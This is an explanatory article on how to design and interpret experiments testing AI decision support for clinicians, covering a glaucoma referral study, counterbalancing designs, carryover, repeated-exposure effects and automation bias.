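With the score, optometrists overestimated urgency for 38% of the patients for whom this was possible, compared with 49% unaided (*p* = 0.013). The researchers think such explanations might help reduce unnecessary treatment. However, the score was not significantly better than advice without an explanation or the feature list on this measure either, so the improvement may come from the advice rather than the explanation.

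Under-calling is the more serious error, since a patient who needs prompt treatment may not get it. The under-calling rate fell from 27% to about 20% with each kind of AI support, but the change was not statistically significant. Only nine of the 20 patients had surgery within a year, so each optometrist saw about two such patients per condition, and the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement.

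### Opinion and performance

At the end, 47 optometrists preferred the score, 27 preferred the feature list, and 11 preferred working alone, the condition in which the group was least accurate. Only two preferred advice with no explanation, although that condition was the fastest and did not differ significantly in accuracy from the other AI conditions.

Optometrists also rated the score slightly higher than bare advice, by about 0.2 points for helpfulness and about 0.3 points for willingness to use the system in practice. Trust did not differ significantly between the AI conditions (*p* = 0.895), even though the share of optometrists who followed wrong advice ranged from 77% to 92%. Confidence and perceived effort did not differ significantly between any of the four conditions.

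On average, optometrists leaned towards denying that they had used the AI's recommendations in their decisions, with mean ratings between 2.67 and 2.83, below the midpoint of the scale. Yet their decisions matched the recommendations 72% to 79% of the time. Many of them may have reached the same decision without the advice. They may also have underestimated how much it influenced them.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, found a sharper conflict between which explanation people preferred and which helped them answer correctly. They asked online workers whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on a plate of food. Sixty-five of the workers saw a simulated AI's recommendations, explained for half of the session by a list of ingredients the AI had recognised and for the other half by photographs of similar plates.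 Most preferred the ingredient list (63%) and trusted it more (65%). They did about equally well with either explanation when the recommendation was right, but when it was wrong they answered correctly 48% of the time with the ingredient list and 63% with the photographs.

The optometrists' preference for the score did not come with a comparable drawback. Of the four conditions, the score had the highest accuracy on average. Compared with advice alone, its only significant disadvantage on the performance measures was that the optometrists took longer. They also followed the advice more closely, which can help or harm. The accuracy results don't show whether the preference was justified.

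Buçinca and colleagues also found that explanations improved accuracy overall, from 68% with a bare recommendation to 74%. Their participants were laypeople judging food, and separate groups saw explained and unexplained recommendations, so the result does not apply directly to optometrists. But it does show that the lack of a significant gain in the glaucoma experiment does not hold for explanations in general.

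### Inconsistencies in the preprint

Some of the reported confidence intervals are wrong. A 95% confidence interval for an average is roughly the average ± 1.96 × SD/√*n*, where SD is the standard deviation and *n* the number of participants. With 87 optometrists, the reported standard deviations for accuracy imply different intervals from those in the preprint:

| Condition | Average (SD) | Interval in the results table | Interval in the text | Interval implied by the SD |
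|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 0.51 (0.16) | 0.46–0.56 | 0.46–0.56 | 0.48–0.54 |
| No explanation | 0.58 (0.22) | 0.56–0.60 | 0.57–0.66 | 0.53–0.63 |
| Feature attribution | 0.60 (0.16) | 0.55–0.64 | 0.55–0.64 | 0.57–0.63 |
| Rule-based score | 0.62 (0.17) | 0.57–0.66 | 0.57–0.66 | 0.58–0.66 |

The two intervals for bare advice differ, and neither fits the standard deviation. The one in the text is identical to the interval for the score, so it is probably a copying error. The one in the results table, 0.56–0.60, is about what the formula gives for *n* = 435, which suggests that someone counted each decision as a separate participant. This error could mislead readers into thinking the score is clearly better than bare advice, because the score's average of 0.62 lies outside the table's interval. That average lies inside the wider interval that the standard deviation implies.

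The agreement rates have a similar discrepancy. For bare advice, the interval is 0.67–0.77 in the results table but 0.70–0.74 in the text. In this case, the wider interval fits the standard deviation.

Other discrepancies concern the opinions and the wording:

- The tests for own use of the advice and for willingness to use the system have exactly the same result, *F*(2,172) = 4.58 and *p* = 0.012, although the averages differ. This could be a coincidence, but one result may have been pasted in place of the other.
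- A summary at the start of the results credits the feature list with making participants use the advice more. The ratings show no such effect: the average was 2.67 with the feature list and 2.67 with bare advice.
- The discussion puts agreement with the AI above 76%. That is true of the average across the three AI conditions, but agreement with bare advice was 72%.
- The researchers refer readers to an appendix for the full set of rating statements, but the preprint has no appendix.

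None of this overturns the main finding. The three accuracy averages agree with the overall figure of 59.9% in the abstract. The effect size of 0.09 also follows from the reported Friedman statistic of 22.3, which gives 0.085 when divided by 87 (the number of participants) times 3 (the number of conditions minus one).

As of August 2025, Gomez and colleagues had not corrected the preprint. *npj Digital Medicine* published a version of the study in 2025, and anyone citing the intervals should check them against that version.

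### Limitations

The main limitation Gomez and colleagues discuss is that optometrists saw the advice while making each decision, so the researchers know whether the final decision matched the advice but not what the optometrist would have decided without it. They suggest asking participants directly whether they agree with the AI, or using a two-step procedure in which participants commit to an answer before seeing the advice.

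The two-step procedure may itself change how clinicians respond to advice. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. One group saw the AI's conclusions from the start, and the other first entered provisional answers. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their answers when it disagreed with them. They also found the AI less useful. A two-step version of the glaucoma experiment would show how much the advice changed each optometrist's answers, but answering first would probably also make the optometrists less likely to change them.

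Gomez and colleagues also warn against generalising from optometrists to other clinicians, especially as some of the significant effects were small, and call for a larger sample. Participants said that a referral decision should take into account topical and systemic medications, peak eye pressure and target pressure. The researchers plan to add earlier field tests, nerve scans and pressure readings to the display. Optometrists would often have such a history for their own patients, so their unaided accuracy in the experiment may underestimate how well they do at work.

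As Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their earlier work, surgery is an imperfect reference standard for worsening glaucoma, because an eye that had surgery might not have got worse without it. Whether a patient has surgery also depends on the surgeon's preferences, the risks of operating and the patient's consent. If an optometrist made a sensible urgent referral and the patient then refused surgery, the experiment would count the referral as a mistake. As in Kraft's sleep experiment, the standard probably also favours the AI, because it had learned to predict surgery, whereas the optometrists were deciding whether a patient should see a specialist.

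## Ordering the conditions and dealing with carryover

The optometrists always judged their first five patients without AI, so some of their improvement on the other 15 could have come from practice. Researchers guard against this by *counterbalancing*, which means varying the order of the conditions and the cases used in each, so that neither the order nor the cases favour a particular condition.

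### Choosing the orders

With three conditions, a researcher can use all six possible orders (ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA). If equal numbers of clinicians follow each order, every condition comes first, second and third equally often, and directly follows each of the others equally often.

The four conditions are no AI advice (A), advice with no explanation (B), advice with a feature attribution (C) and advice with a rule-based score (D). They have 24 possible orders, which is too many for most clinician studies, but four well-chosen orders are enough.

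| Group | First block | Second block | Third block | Fourth block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Every letter appears once in each row and once in each column, which makes this a *Latin square*. Each condition therefore gets each position once. The square also balances what comes immediately before each condition:

- Group 1 goes from A to B, B to D and D to C.
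- Group 2 goes from B to C, C to A and A to D.
- Group 3 goes from C to D, D to B and B to A.
- Group 4 goes from D to A, A to C and C to B.

Four letters form 12 ordered pairs, and each pair occurs here in adjacent positions exactly once. Statisticians call a design with this property a *Williams design*. Many Latin squares lack it, including the obvious one (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC). That square balances position, but A comes immediately before B in three of the four rows and never immediately before C or D. If working unaided (A) made clinicians more careful in the next block, only bare advice (B) would benefit.

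The first row of the Williams design is ABDC, and each new row moves every letter one step along the alphabet, with D going back to A. The steps between neighbouring letters in the first row are one (A to B), two (B to D) and three (D round to C). Because these steps all differ, each condition directly follows every other exactly once across the four rows. With three conditions, steps of one and two lead back to the starting letter, so three rows cannot balance the pairs and the researcher needs all six possible orders.

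### Rotating the cases

The same problem arises with cases. If the unaided condition always has the same five patients and they happen to be difficult, the AI will seem more helpful than it is. A researcher with 20 patients can divide them into four sets and rotate the sets through the conditions. For clinicians who follow the order ABDC, the rotation looks like this:

| Subgroup | First block | Second block | Third block | Fourth block |
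|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | A, set 1 | B, set 2 | D, set 3 | C, set 4 |
| 1b | A, set 2 | B, set 3 | D, set 4 | C, set 1 |
| 1c | A, set 3 | B, set 4 | D, set 1 | C, set 2 |
| 1d | A, set 4 | B, set 1 | D, set 2 | C, set 3 |

Doing the same for the other three orders gives 16 subgroups. Each condition then appears with each set of patients once in each position. The number of clinicians should be a multiple of 16, such as 80 or 96. A design with three conditions and three sets of patients needs 18 subgroups.

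Gomez and colleagues put the three AI conditions in random order for each optometrist, which avoids bias on average but does not guarantee balance in a particular sample. With 87 optometrists, the number who saw the score before the other two kinds of advice had an expected value of 29 and a standard deviation of √(87 × 1/3 × 2/3), or about 4.4, so any number from 20 to 38 would have been unremarkable. Assigning the six possible orders in rotation would have kept that number between 28 and 30.

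The difference matters more in small studies. If a researcher flips a coin to choose between two orders for each of 16 clinicians, the split will be 11 to 5 or more uneven about one time in five. It is better to fix the number of clinicians in each order beforehand and then randomly assign clinicians to them.

### Different cases, repeated cases and second looks

So far, each clinician has seen different cases in each condition. Researchers can also show the same cases twice, or ask for an answer before they reveal the advice. Each layout can confuse the effect of the AI with something else:

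| Layout | What may be mixed with the effect of the AI | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Different cases in each condition | Case difficulty | Rotate the sets of cases |
| Same cases after a gap | Memory of the cases | Wait longer and counterbalance the order |
| Unaided answer, then advice on the same case | A second look at the case, and anchoring on the first answer | Give some clinicians a second look without advice |

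One large experiment with chest X-rays used three designs. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed the public data on 227 of the radiologists. Of these, 159 read different cases with and without AI, 33 read the same cases with and without AI in separate sessions, and 35 received the AI's predictions when they reviewed their cases a second time.

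*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which 107 of these radiologists read different cases in each condition. Each read 60 cases in four blocks of 15, with or without AI and with or without the patient's clinical history. The order of the blocks and the assignment of cases to them were randomized. This prevents systematic bias, but differences in difficulty between cases still add noise.

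Martin estimated how the benefit a radiologist gets from AI depends on their unaided accuracy, and the estimates suggest how much precision a researcher gains by holding the case constant. The standard error, a measure of uncertainty, was 0.40 percentage points for the 159 radiologists who read different cases, 0.36 for the 35 who took a second look, and 0.14 for the 33 who reread the cases in separate sessions. The last two groups were each about a fifth the size of the first but gave equal or better precision. The comparison slightly favors the group of 33, because they judged each case four times, which also made their averages steadier.

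#### Washout periods

Showing the same cases twice works only if clinicians forget them in between. A *washout period* is a gap between sessions that lets memories and other effects of the first session fade. It is most useful in a *crossover* design, in which some clinicians start with AI and the others start without it.

Many studies have a washout period or a counterbalanced order, but not both. *Effects of a comprehensive brain computed tomography deep learning model* describes 32 radiologists who read 2,848 cases unaided and, after a washout period, read them all again with AI. They probably didn't remember most of the scans. But they had practised on nearly 3,000 cases before they first used the AI, and because the order was fixed, any improvement from that practice counts towards the AI's apparent benefit. *Integration of Artificial Intelligence Decision Aids to Reduce Workload and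 Enhance Efficiency*, on thyroid nodules, used a four-week washout and acknowledges that a crossover would have been more rigorous. The three radiologists in *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* read 50 X-rays twice in counterbalanced order but with no formal washout. Memory may have helped them on the second reading, though it should have helped about equally in both conditions.

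*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) used a crossover design with a 28-day washout. Hungarian high-school students labelled 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, once alone and once with a deliberately fallible AI. In the AI session, they gave a first answer, saw the advice and then gave a final answer. Because the participants were not clinicians, the study shows how the design works but not how clinicians behave.

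This design gives two estimates of the AI's effect. Accuracy rose from 60.4% in the unaided session to 65.3% in the AI session. Within the AI session, students changed 184 wrong answers to right ones and 59 right answers to wrong ones, which is also a net gain of 4.9 points. Their first answers in the AI session were exactly as accurate as those in the unaided session, so having to answer first does not seem to have changed how well they read the images.

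Participants may not return after a washout, however. Of the 68 students who enrolled, 17 missed the second session, seven from the group that started without AI and ten from the group that started with it. Performance can also change between sessions. Baltay and colleagues rescored the 27 images that a panel of radiologists could classify clearly and found that answers were worse in the second session (odds ratio 0.76), perhaps because the students were less interested by then. Since about half of them had AI in each session, the decline affected both conditions. Adjusting for it changed the estimated odds ratio for AI only from 1.16 to 1.19.

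### Answering before or after the advice

The layout with a second look supplies the unaided answer that the glaucoma experiment lacked, and that measures such as weight of advice require.

A clinician who looks at an X-ray twice may notice something new even without advice. Martin points out that the second-look comparison in the chest X-ray data combines the effect of access to AI with the effect of seeing the case again. A control group that reviews its answers without advice would show how much of the change comes from the second look alone.

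Anchoring on the first answer has the opposite effect. The experiment by Fogliato and colleagues suggests that it can make advice look less influential than it would be if clinicians saw it from the start. Researchers should therefore test the workflow that the clinic will use. If the software will display its advice as soon as a record opens, the experiment should do the same rather than ask for an answer first.

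The labels "AI-first" and "human-first" can mislead, because some researchers use them for the order of blocks. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested a system called AICare with 16 participants in nephrology (kidney medicine) and obstetrics, including nurses and medical students. AICare shows how a patient's predicted risk has changed from visit to visit, which findings influenced the prediction most, and a written recommendation from a language model. Each participant judged ten past patients, five with AICare and five with a plain summary of the same kinds of data. The nine "AI-first" participants began with the AICare block, and the seven "human-first" participants began with the unaided block. Nobody gave an unaided answer and then saw advice on the same patient, so the experiment did not test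 whether people anchor on their first answer.

Participants reported significantly less mental workload with AICare than without it (41.6 vs. 47.5 out of 100) and significantly more confidence (3.71 vs. 3.29 out of 5). Zhu and colleagues compared accuracy only for the eight participants from one nephrology department, who were 72.5% accurate with AICare and 62.5% without it. The difference, an average of half a patient per participant, was far from significant (*p* = 0.619).

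They report the effect of order only for trust. The AI-first group rated its trust in AICare at 5.19 out of 7 and the human-first group at 5.18 (*p* = 0.987). This is weak evidence that order didn't matter, because with groups this small, a true difference of nearly 0.9 points in either direction would fit the data. Participants also rated their trust only once, after all ten patients, when everyone had used AICare. The ratings therefore cannot show whether using AICare first changed how the AI-first group judged its five unaided patients.

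### Should the unaided condition come first?

Putting the unaided condition first keeps the baseline free of anything clinicians learn from the AI. An optometrist who has seen several scorecards knows which findings lower the score most, and may keep using that knowledge when the scorecard is gone. If the unaided condition came last, it would measure the optometrist's own skill plus whatever the AI had taught them.

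The disadvantage is that the effect of AI is mixed with the effects of practice and fatigue. Suppose practice raises accuracy by 2 percentage points with each block. The AI conditions fill the second, third and fourth blocks, so they gain an average of (2 + 4 + 6)/3 = 4 points over the unaided condition. In the glaucoma experiment, accuracy was 9.1 points higher with AI, but only 5.1 of those points would come from the AI. If fatigue instead lowered accuracy by 2 points per block, the AI's true effect would be 13.1 points.

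Neither effect is likely to have been large. The session was short, and the procedure Gomez and colleagues describe did not include telling optometrists whether their answers were right, so they had little opportunity to learn from their mistakes. The effect of bare advice on speed is more doubtful. The first five patients were also the optometrists' first experience of the main task's screen, so part of the time they later saved with bare advice may have come from knowing where to look.

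Practice does not bias comparisons among the three AI conditions on average, because each was equally likely to come second, third or fourth. The finding that optometrists took longer with an explanation than with bare advice is therefore more secure than the finding that bare advice saved time compared with working alone.

A researcher can keep the clean baseline and still check for practice by adding a second unaided block at the end. If clinicians perform differently in the two unaided blocks, the difference could come from practice, fatigue or something they learned from the AI. To tell these apart, the researcher also needs a control group that works unaided throughout.

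### Why counterbalancing does not remove unequal carryover

Carryover cancels out only if it is equally strong in both directions. Take bare advice (B) and the score (D), with half of the clinicians in each order. Let *b* and *d* be accuracy in the two conditions without any carryover. Let *c*_B be the change that a block of bare advice causes in the next block, and *c*_D the change that a block with the score causes. The averages across both orders are

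- bare advice: [*b* + (*b* + *c*_D)]/2 = *b* + *c*_D/2
- score: [*d* + (*d* + *c*_B)]/2 = *d* + *c*_B/2

so the measured advantage of the score is (*d* − *b*) + (*c*_B − *c*_D)/2.

Suppose that true accuracy is 58% with bare advice and 62% with the score. Clinicians who see the score first learn which findings matter and gain 4 points in their next block, while those who see bare advice first learn nothing from it. If half the clinicians start with each condition, accuracy averages 60% with bare advice and 62% with the score. The experiment therefore measures an advantage of 2 points for the score instead of 4. Recruiting more clinicians would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

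A Williams design with four conditions reduces the error from half of the difference in carryover to a quarter, because each condition follows each of the other three. Researchers can also use the design to estimate the carryover from each condition and subtract it. That calculation assumes carryover lasts for only one block and has the same effect whichever condition comes next. A clinician who has learned something from a scorecard may well remember it for longer than one block.

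For the same reason, a washout does not prevent all carryover. A month's break can make clinicians forget individual patients, but they may still remember a useful rule.

Researchers can avoid carryover between AI conditions by analysing only the first AI block that each clinician completed. In the glaucoma experiment, this would leave about 29 optometrists per AI condition instead of 87, and each condition would have different optometrists.

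Carryover is also difficult to test for. Baltay and colleagues found no significant sign of it (*p* = 0.554). However, in a two-session crossover this test compares people who followed different orders, here 27 students with 24, so only a large carryover would have been easy to detect.

### Trust within a session

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) is a pilot study that tracked trust from case to case among 59 nurses and nine physicians. Each participant judged 21 short fictional cases from one of two series. For each case, they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation and answered three questions about trust, transparency and willingness to act on it. They then learned whether the recommendation was correct. The researchers averaged the three answers for each case into a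 trust score from 1 to 7.

Both series began with four correct recommendations, followed by two wrong ones. In series A, average trust rose from 5.04 on the first case to 5.38 on the fourth, then fell to 3.56 on the fifth. Participants gave this last rating before they learned that the recommendation was wrong, so many must have found it less convincing. Even so, participants across both series accepted half of the wrong recommendations.

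Over the whole session, trust fell by 0.056 points per case in series A, or about 1.1 points from the first case to the last, after adjustment for whether each recommendation was correct. It hardly changed in series B. The two series had different cases, some of the later errors came at different points, and only series B had a 45-second time limit, so the study cannot show which of these differences mattered.

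After the researchers adjusted for other factors, a trust rating one point higher on one case also predicted a rating 0.27 points higher on the next. This could be carryover, or some people may give higher ratings throughout. Choudhury and colleagues do not treat it as proof that one rating influenced the next.

If one condition has its wrong recommendation early and another has it late, clinicians may become suspicious at different points. Randomising the order of cases within each block, as Gomez and colleagues did, prevents this from consistently favouring one condition. Withholding feedback also makes it harder for clinicians to notice the errors, but it makes the experiment less like a clinic where they eventually learn what happened to the patient.

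### Four effects of repeated exposure

Hospitals need to know about carryover, even though it can be a nuisance in a short experiment, because a clinician who uses an AI system every day may come to trust it too much, ignore it or learn from it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that describe these changes.

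Let *Y*ₜ(past, now) be the average quality of decision number *t*. "Past" is 1 if clinicians had AI for all their earlier decisions and 0 if they had it for none. "Now" is 1 if they have AI for the current decision and 0 if they don't.

| Effect | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Global, τₜ | *Y*ₜ(1, 1) − *Y*ₜ(0, 0) | What if clinicians always had AI instead of never? |
| Immediate, δₜ | *Y*ₜ(0, 1) − *Y*ₜ(0, 0) | What happens the first time they get it? |
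| Habituation, Δₜ | *Y*ₜ(1, 1) − *Y*ₜ(0, 1) | How does experience with AI change their use of it? |
| Skilling, λₜ | *Y*ₜ(1, 0) − *Y*ₜ(0, 0) | How well do they work after losing it? |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. Suppose that at their 20th decision, clinicians who have never had AI are right 60% of the time. Those getting it for the first time are right 66% of the time, those who have always had it 63%, and those who have just lost it 57%. The immediate effect is +6 points, the habituation effect is −3 and the global effect is +3, so half of the initial benefit has disappeared. The skilling effect is −3, so clinicians now do worse alone than if they had never used AI. A trial that measured only the global effect would find a gain of 3 points but would not detect the habituation effect or the loss of skill.

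If AI is harmful at first but becomes helpful with experience, clinicians may need realistic training before they use it with patients. If AI helps at first but the benefit fades, clinicians may be relying on it too much or ignoring it, and Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which.

The glaucoma experiment could not measure the skilling effect, because nobody returned to working unaided. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) describes a design that measures it. Novices learned to diagnose lung cancer in a 25-minute workshop with ten real cases and then diagnosed further cases. The researchers randomised whether novices had AI in the workshop and, separately, whether they had it for the later cases, giving four groups of 84. Comparing the group that had AI only in the workshop with the group that never had it shows what people retained. In a second experiment, one group had AI for the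 first 15 cases but not the last 15.

Such designs are uncommon. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, 149 of them in medicine, and found that only 51 (18.6%) examined whether the effect changed with repeated exposure or persisted after the assistance ended, although every trial included people who used the algorithm more than once. The AI tool Elicit did the searching and screening. One researcher checked the extracted data and corrected this item for 36 trials, so the exact count is less certain than the overall pattern.

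### A model of growing automation bias

Wang and Baiocchi use simple models to show how changing behaviour can distort a trial. One describes growing *automation bias*, in which people follow automated advice more readily the more they have used it. The probability that a clinician's decision matches the AI's recommendation is

*q*₀ + β_Z *Z*ₜ + β_S *S*ₜ*Z*ₜ

where *Z*ₜ is 1 if the clinician sees the advice and 0 otherwise. The first term is how often they would match it anyway, β_Z is the immediate influence of seeing the advice, and β_S is the additional influence of past exposure. Exposure starts at *S*₁ = 0 and changes after each decision:

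*S*ₜ = ρ*S*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − ρ)*Z*ₜ₋₁

A higher ρ gives more weight to older experience.

Suppose that *q*₀ = 0.6, β_Z = 0.1, β_S = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5. The clinician chooses between two options, the AI is right 80% of the time, and the clinician is equally likely to follow it whether it is right or wrong. If *a* is the probability of agreement, accuracy is 0.8*a* + 0.2(1 − *a*). Without advice, this is always 56%. For a clinician who always has AI, the first four decisions look like this:

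| Decision | Exposure *S*ₜ | Agreement | Accuracy | Global effect | Effect if AI appears on a random half of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70% | 62% | 6 points | 6 points |
| 2 | 0.5 | 80% | 68% | 12 points | 9 points |
| 3 | 0.75 | 85% | 71% | 15 points | 10.5 points |
| 4 | 0.875 | 87.5% | 72.5% | 16.5 points | 11.3 points |

The immediate effect stays at 6 points, and habituation accounts for the rest. Accuracy improves because the AI is usually right. But when it is wrong, the clinician follows it 70% of the time at the first decision and 87.5% by the fourth. Growing automation bias can therefore raise average accuracy while making clinicians worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

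The last column is for an *interleaved* trial, which randomises AI separately for each case. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) used this design. Each physician judged 12 images in random order, three with no AI, three with bare advice and three with each of two kinds of explanation. Interleaving spreads practice and fatigue evenly across conditions. But if clinicians have AI for only half of the cases, they build up only half as much exposure to it on average. In the example, the true global effect averages 12.4 points over the four decisions, and the interleaved trial would estimate 9.2. As the number of decisions grows, the true effect approaches 18 points and the estimate approaches 12.

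In Wang and Baiocchi's general formula, the bias in a long trial approaches −(1 − *p*)(2μ − 1)β_S, where *p* is the share of cases with AI and μ is the AI's accuracy. Here that is −0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = −0.06, or 6 points too low. In another of their models, clinicians grow tired of mistaken advice and increasingly ignore the AI. An interleaved trial then makes a reasonably accurate AI look more helpful than it would be in constant use, because clinicians see fewer of its mistakes.

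### The stepped double wedge

To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge*. Some clinicians always have AI, some never have it, some start using it at different times and some stop at different times. With four decisions, there are eight groups:

| Group | Decision 1 | Decision 2 | Decision 3 | Decision 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | – | – | – |
| Start at 4 | – | – | – | AI |
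| Start at 3 | – | – | AI | AI |
| Start at 2 | – | AI | AI | AI |
| Always | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Stop at 4 | AI | AI | AI | – |
| Stop at 3 | AI | AI | – | – |
| Stop at 2 | AI | – | – | – |

At decision 3, the "Always" and "Stop at 4" groups have had AI every time, while the "Never" and "Start at 4" groups have never had it. The difference between these two pairs gives the global effect. The "Start at 3" group has just received AI, so comparing it with the groups that have never had it gives the immediate effect, and comparing it with the groups that have always had it gives the habituation effect. The "Stop at 3" group has just lost AI, so comparing it with the groups that have never had it gives the skilling effect.

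This design needs many clinicians because each comparison uses only some of them. With 80 clinicians divided equally, estimating the skilling effect at decision 3 means comparing 10 clinicians with 20. If each makes one decision and accuracy is about 60%, the standard error is roughly 19 percentage points, which is too large to detect a loss of 3 points. Comparing different people also adds noise.

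Wang and Baiocchi simulated growing automation bias to find how many clinicians the double wedge needs to estimate the average global effect more accurately than an interleaved trial. It needed about 175 when past exposure had a strong influence (β_S = 0.2), 833 when the influence was half as strong and 3,678 when it was a quarter as strong. The median trial in their review had 89 participants. An interleaved trial of that size may give the better estimate of the global effect despite its bias, but it cannot separate the immediate, habituation and skilling effects without further assumptions.

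The double wedge is also difficult to run in a hospital. The software has to follow a separate schedule for each clinician, and if colleagues influence one another's opinion of the AI, researchers may have to randomise whole clinics. For small studies, Wang and Baiocchi suggest considering a simpler trial that assigns each clinician to have AI either always or never. This estimates the global effect more efficiently than the double wedge, but it cannot measure the other three effects.

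## Choosing cases so that AI accuracy is equal across conditions

Rotating the order of conditions and the sets of cases does not help if the advice itself is better in one condition than in another. In the glaucoma project, the neural network was about 77% accurate in the test set and the points score about 71%. Suppose that clinicians follow either model 75% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, and that the decisions in which they depart from it are equally accurate under both. Their accuracy will then be higher with the neural network by

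0.75 × (77 − 71) = 4.5 percentage points,

even if the explanations have no effect at all.

The gap depends somewhat on what we assume happens when clinicians reject the advice. In a task with only two options, a clinician who rejects wrong advice is always right, and the weaker model gives more wrong advice to reject, so the gap is (0.75 − 0.25) × 6 = 3 points.

Either figure exceeds the 2-point gaps between neighbouring AI conditions in the optometrist experiment. The confound would also have put the rule-based score at a disadvantage, because its model was less accurate, and could have hidden a real 4-point advantage over advice with no explanation.

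### Matching and dealing the cases

Gomez and colleagues avoided this problem with *matched cases*, chosen so that the AI advice was equally accurate in every AI condition. They kept only patients for whom the neural network and the points score made the same prediction. They then grouped these patients by the timing of surgery and by whether the prediction was correct, and assigned the same number from each group to each condition.

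| Group | Patients | Dealt to each condition |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery within 3 months, predicted correctly | 4 | 1 |
| Surgery within 3–12 months, predicted correctly | 4 | 1 |
| No surgery within a year, predicted correctly | 8 | 2 |
| Predicted wrongly by both models | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 5 |

The computer assigned patients to conditions at random within each group, separately for each optometrist. Sorting the patients first makes a large difference when each condition has only five patients. If the computer had simply shuffled all 20, 28% of optometrists would have had no wrongly predicted patients in a given condition (100% AI accuracy), and 25% would have had two or more (60% accuracy or lower).

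The unaided condition also included one of the four wrongly predicted patients, although the optometrists saw no advice there. Patients for whom two models make wrong predictions are probably difficult for people too, so leaving them out would have made the unaided cases easier. With one of the four in the unaided condition, each optometrist saw only three wrong recommendations in the whole session.

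Those unaided decisions also show how often optometrists reach the model's wrong answer by themselves, but Gomez and colleagues do not report this. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) reports how often physicians made the AI's mistake with and without seeing its diagnosis. The AI produced a diagnosis in every consultation, but the software hid it in the unaided condition. When the diagnosis was wrong, physicians who could see it made the same mistake in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for physicians who could not. The difference was not statistically significant, and much of what looks like physicians following the AI may have been coincidence.

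### Patients on whom the models disagree

Matching isolates the effect of the display by excluding from the experiment the patients for whom the choice of model matters, namely those on whom the two models disagree. The neural network identified only 35% of the test patients who had surgery within three months and the points score identified 69%, so the models must have disagreed on at least 34% of these patients. Among the patients who had no surgery within a year, the network classified 92% correctly and the score 76%, so the models must have disagreed on at least 16%.

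A hospital choosing between the two systems needs to know about exactly these patients. To compare the whole systems, researchers would take a representative sample of patients and let each model give its own advice. This is a legitimate experiment, but its result would combine the effects of the model and the display, so it would not show whether a scorecard is a better explanation than a list of features.

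Spitzer and colleagues defend this kind of package comparison. They say the difference in accuracy between their language model's formats was intentional, because hospitals would get better answers along with the reasoning. The step-by-step format was right on one more of their 20 cases than the plain diagnosis. Radiologists followed correct diagnoses about 90% of the time, so that one case could account for up to 4.5 percentage points of the 7.2-point difference between the two groups.

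### Errors of different kinds

Equal accuracy does not make the errors equal. Three of the four wrongly predicted patients were false alarms (an urgent referral for someone who had no surgery within a year), and the fourth was a miss (no referral for someone who had surgery within three months). Each optometrist therefore met the miss in only one of the four conditions, and for about a quarter of them this was the unaided condition, so they never saw the AI miss anyone. (The preprint puts misses at around 30% of the AI's errors, slightly more than the 25% that this selection implies.)

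For a single optometrist, comparing responses to wrong advice in two conditions may therefore mean comparing a miss with a false alarm. Across all 87 optometrists the imbalance should be modest, though one condition could easily have 13 more misses than another by chance. If optometrists accepted false alarms 30 percentage points more often than misses, their rate of agreement with wrong advice would shift by 0.30 × 13/87, or about 4.5 points. The feature list and advice alone differed by 15 points, so an uneven spread of misses is unlikely to explain the difference.

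The design is much weaker for testing whether explanations help clinicians catch a miss. Only about 22 optometrists faced the miss in each condition, and all of them saw the same patient. Giving every condition one miss and one false alarm while keeping the AI 80% accurate would have required ten patients per condition, or 40 in total.

All four errors were also two categories away from the correct answer, so an optometrist who doubted a false alarm and chose a referral within three to twelve months instead of an urgent one was still wrong. The published averages suggest that this happened often. When given advice but no explanation, optometrists agreed with 72% of all recommendations. A fifth of the recommendations were wrong, and optometrists accepted 77% of those, which accounts for 15.4 of the 72 points. The other 56.6 points are correct decisions that matched correct advice. Overall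 accuracy was 58%, so only 1.4 points can have come from patients for whom the AI was wrong. Optometrists therefore chose the right category for about 7% of these patients. The same calculation gives about 2% with the feature list and none with the score, though all three results are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

An explanation that made optometrists more suspicious of bad advice would therefore hardly improve their accuracy unless it led them to move their answers two categories away from that advice. Including cases where the AI was wrong by only one category would have made the test fairer.

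### Explanations of unequal quality

Two models can give the same advice for different reasons and with different degrees of certainty. A patient may score 342 on the card, well inside the urgent range, while the neural network's probability is barely above its cut-off. When the advice is wrong, an optometrist might doubt it if the score is just inside the urgent range but trust it if the score is far inside. With only four wrongly predicted patients, chance largely determined which kind of score the optometrists saw.

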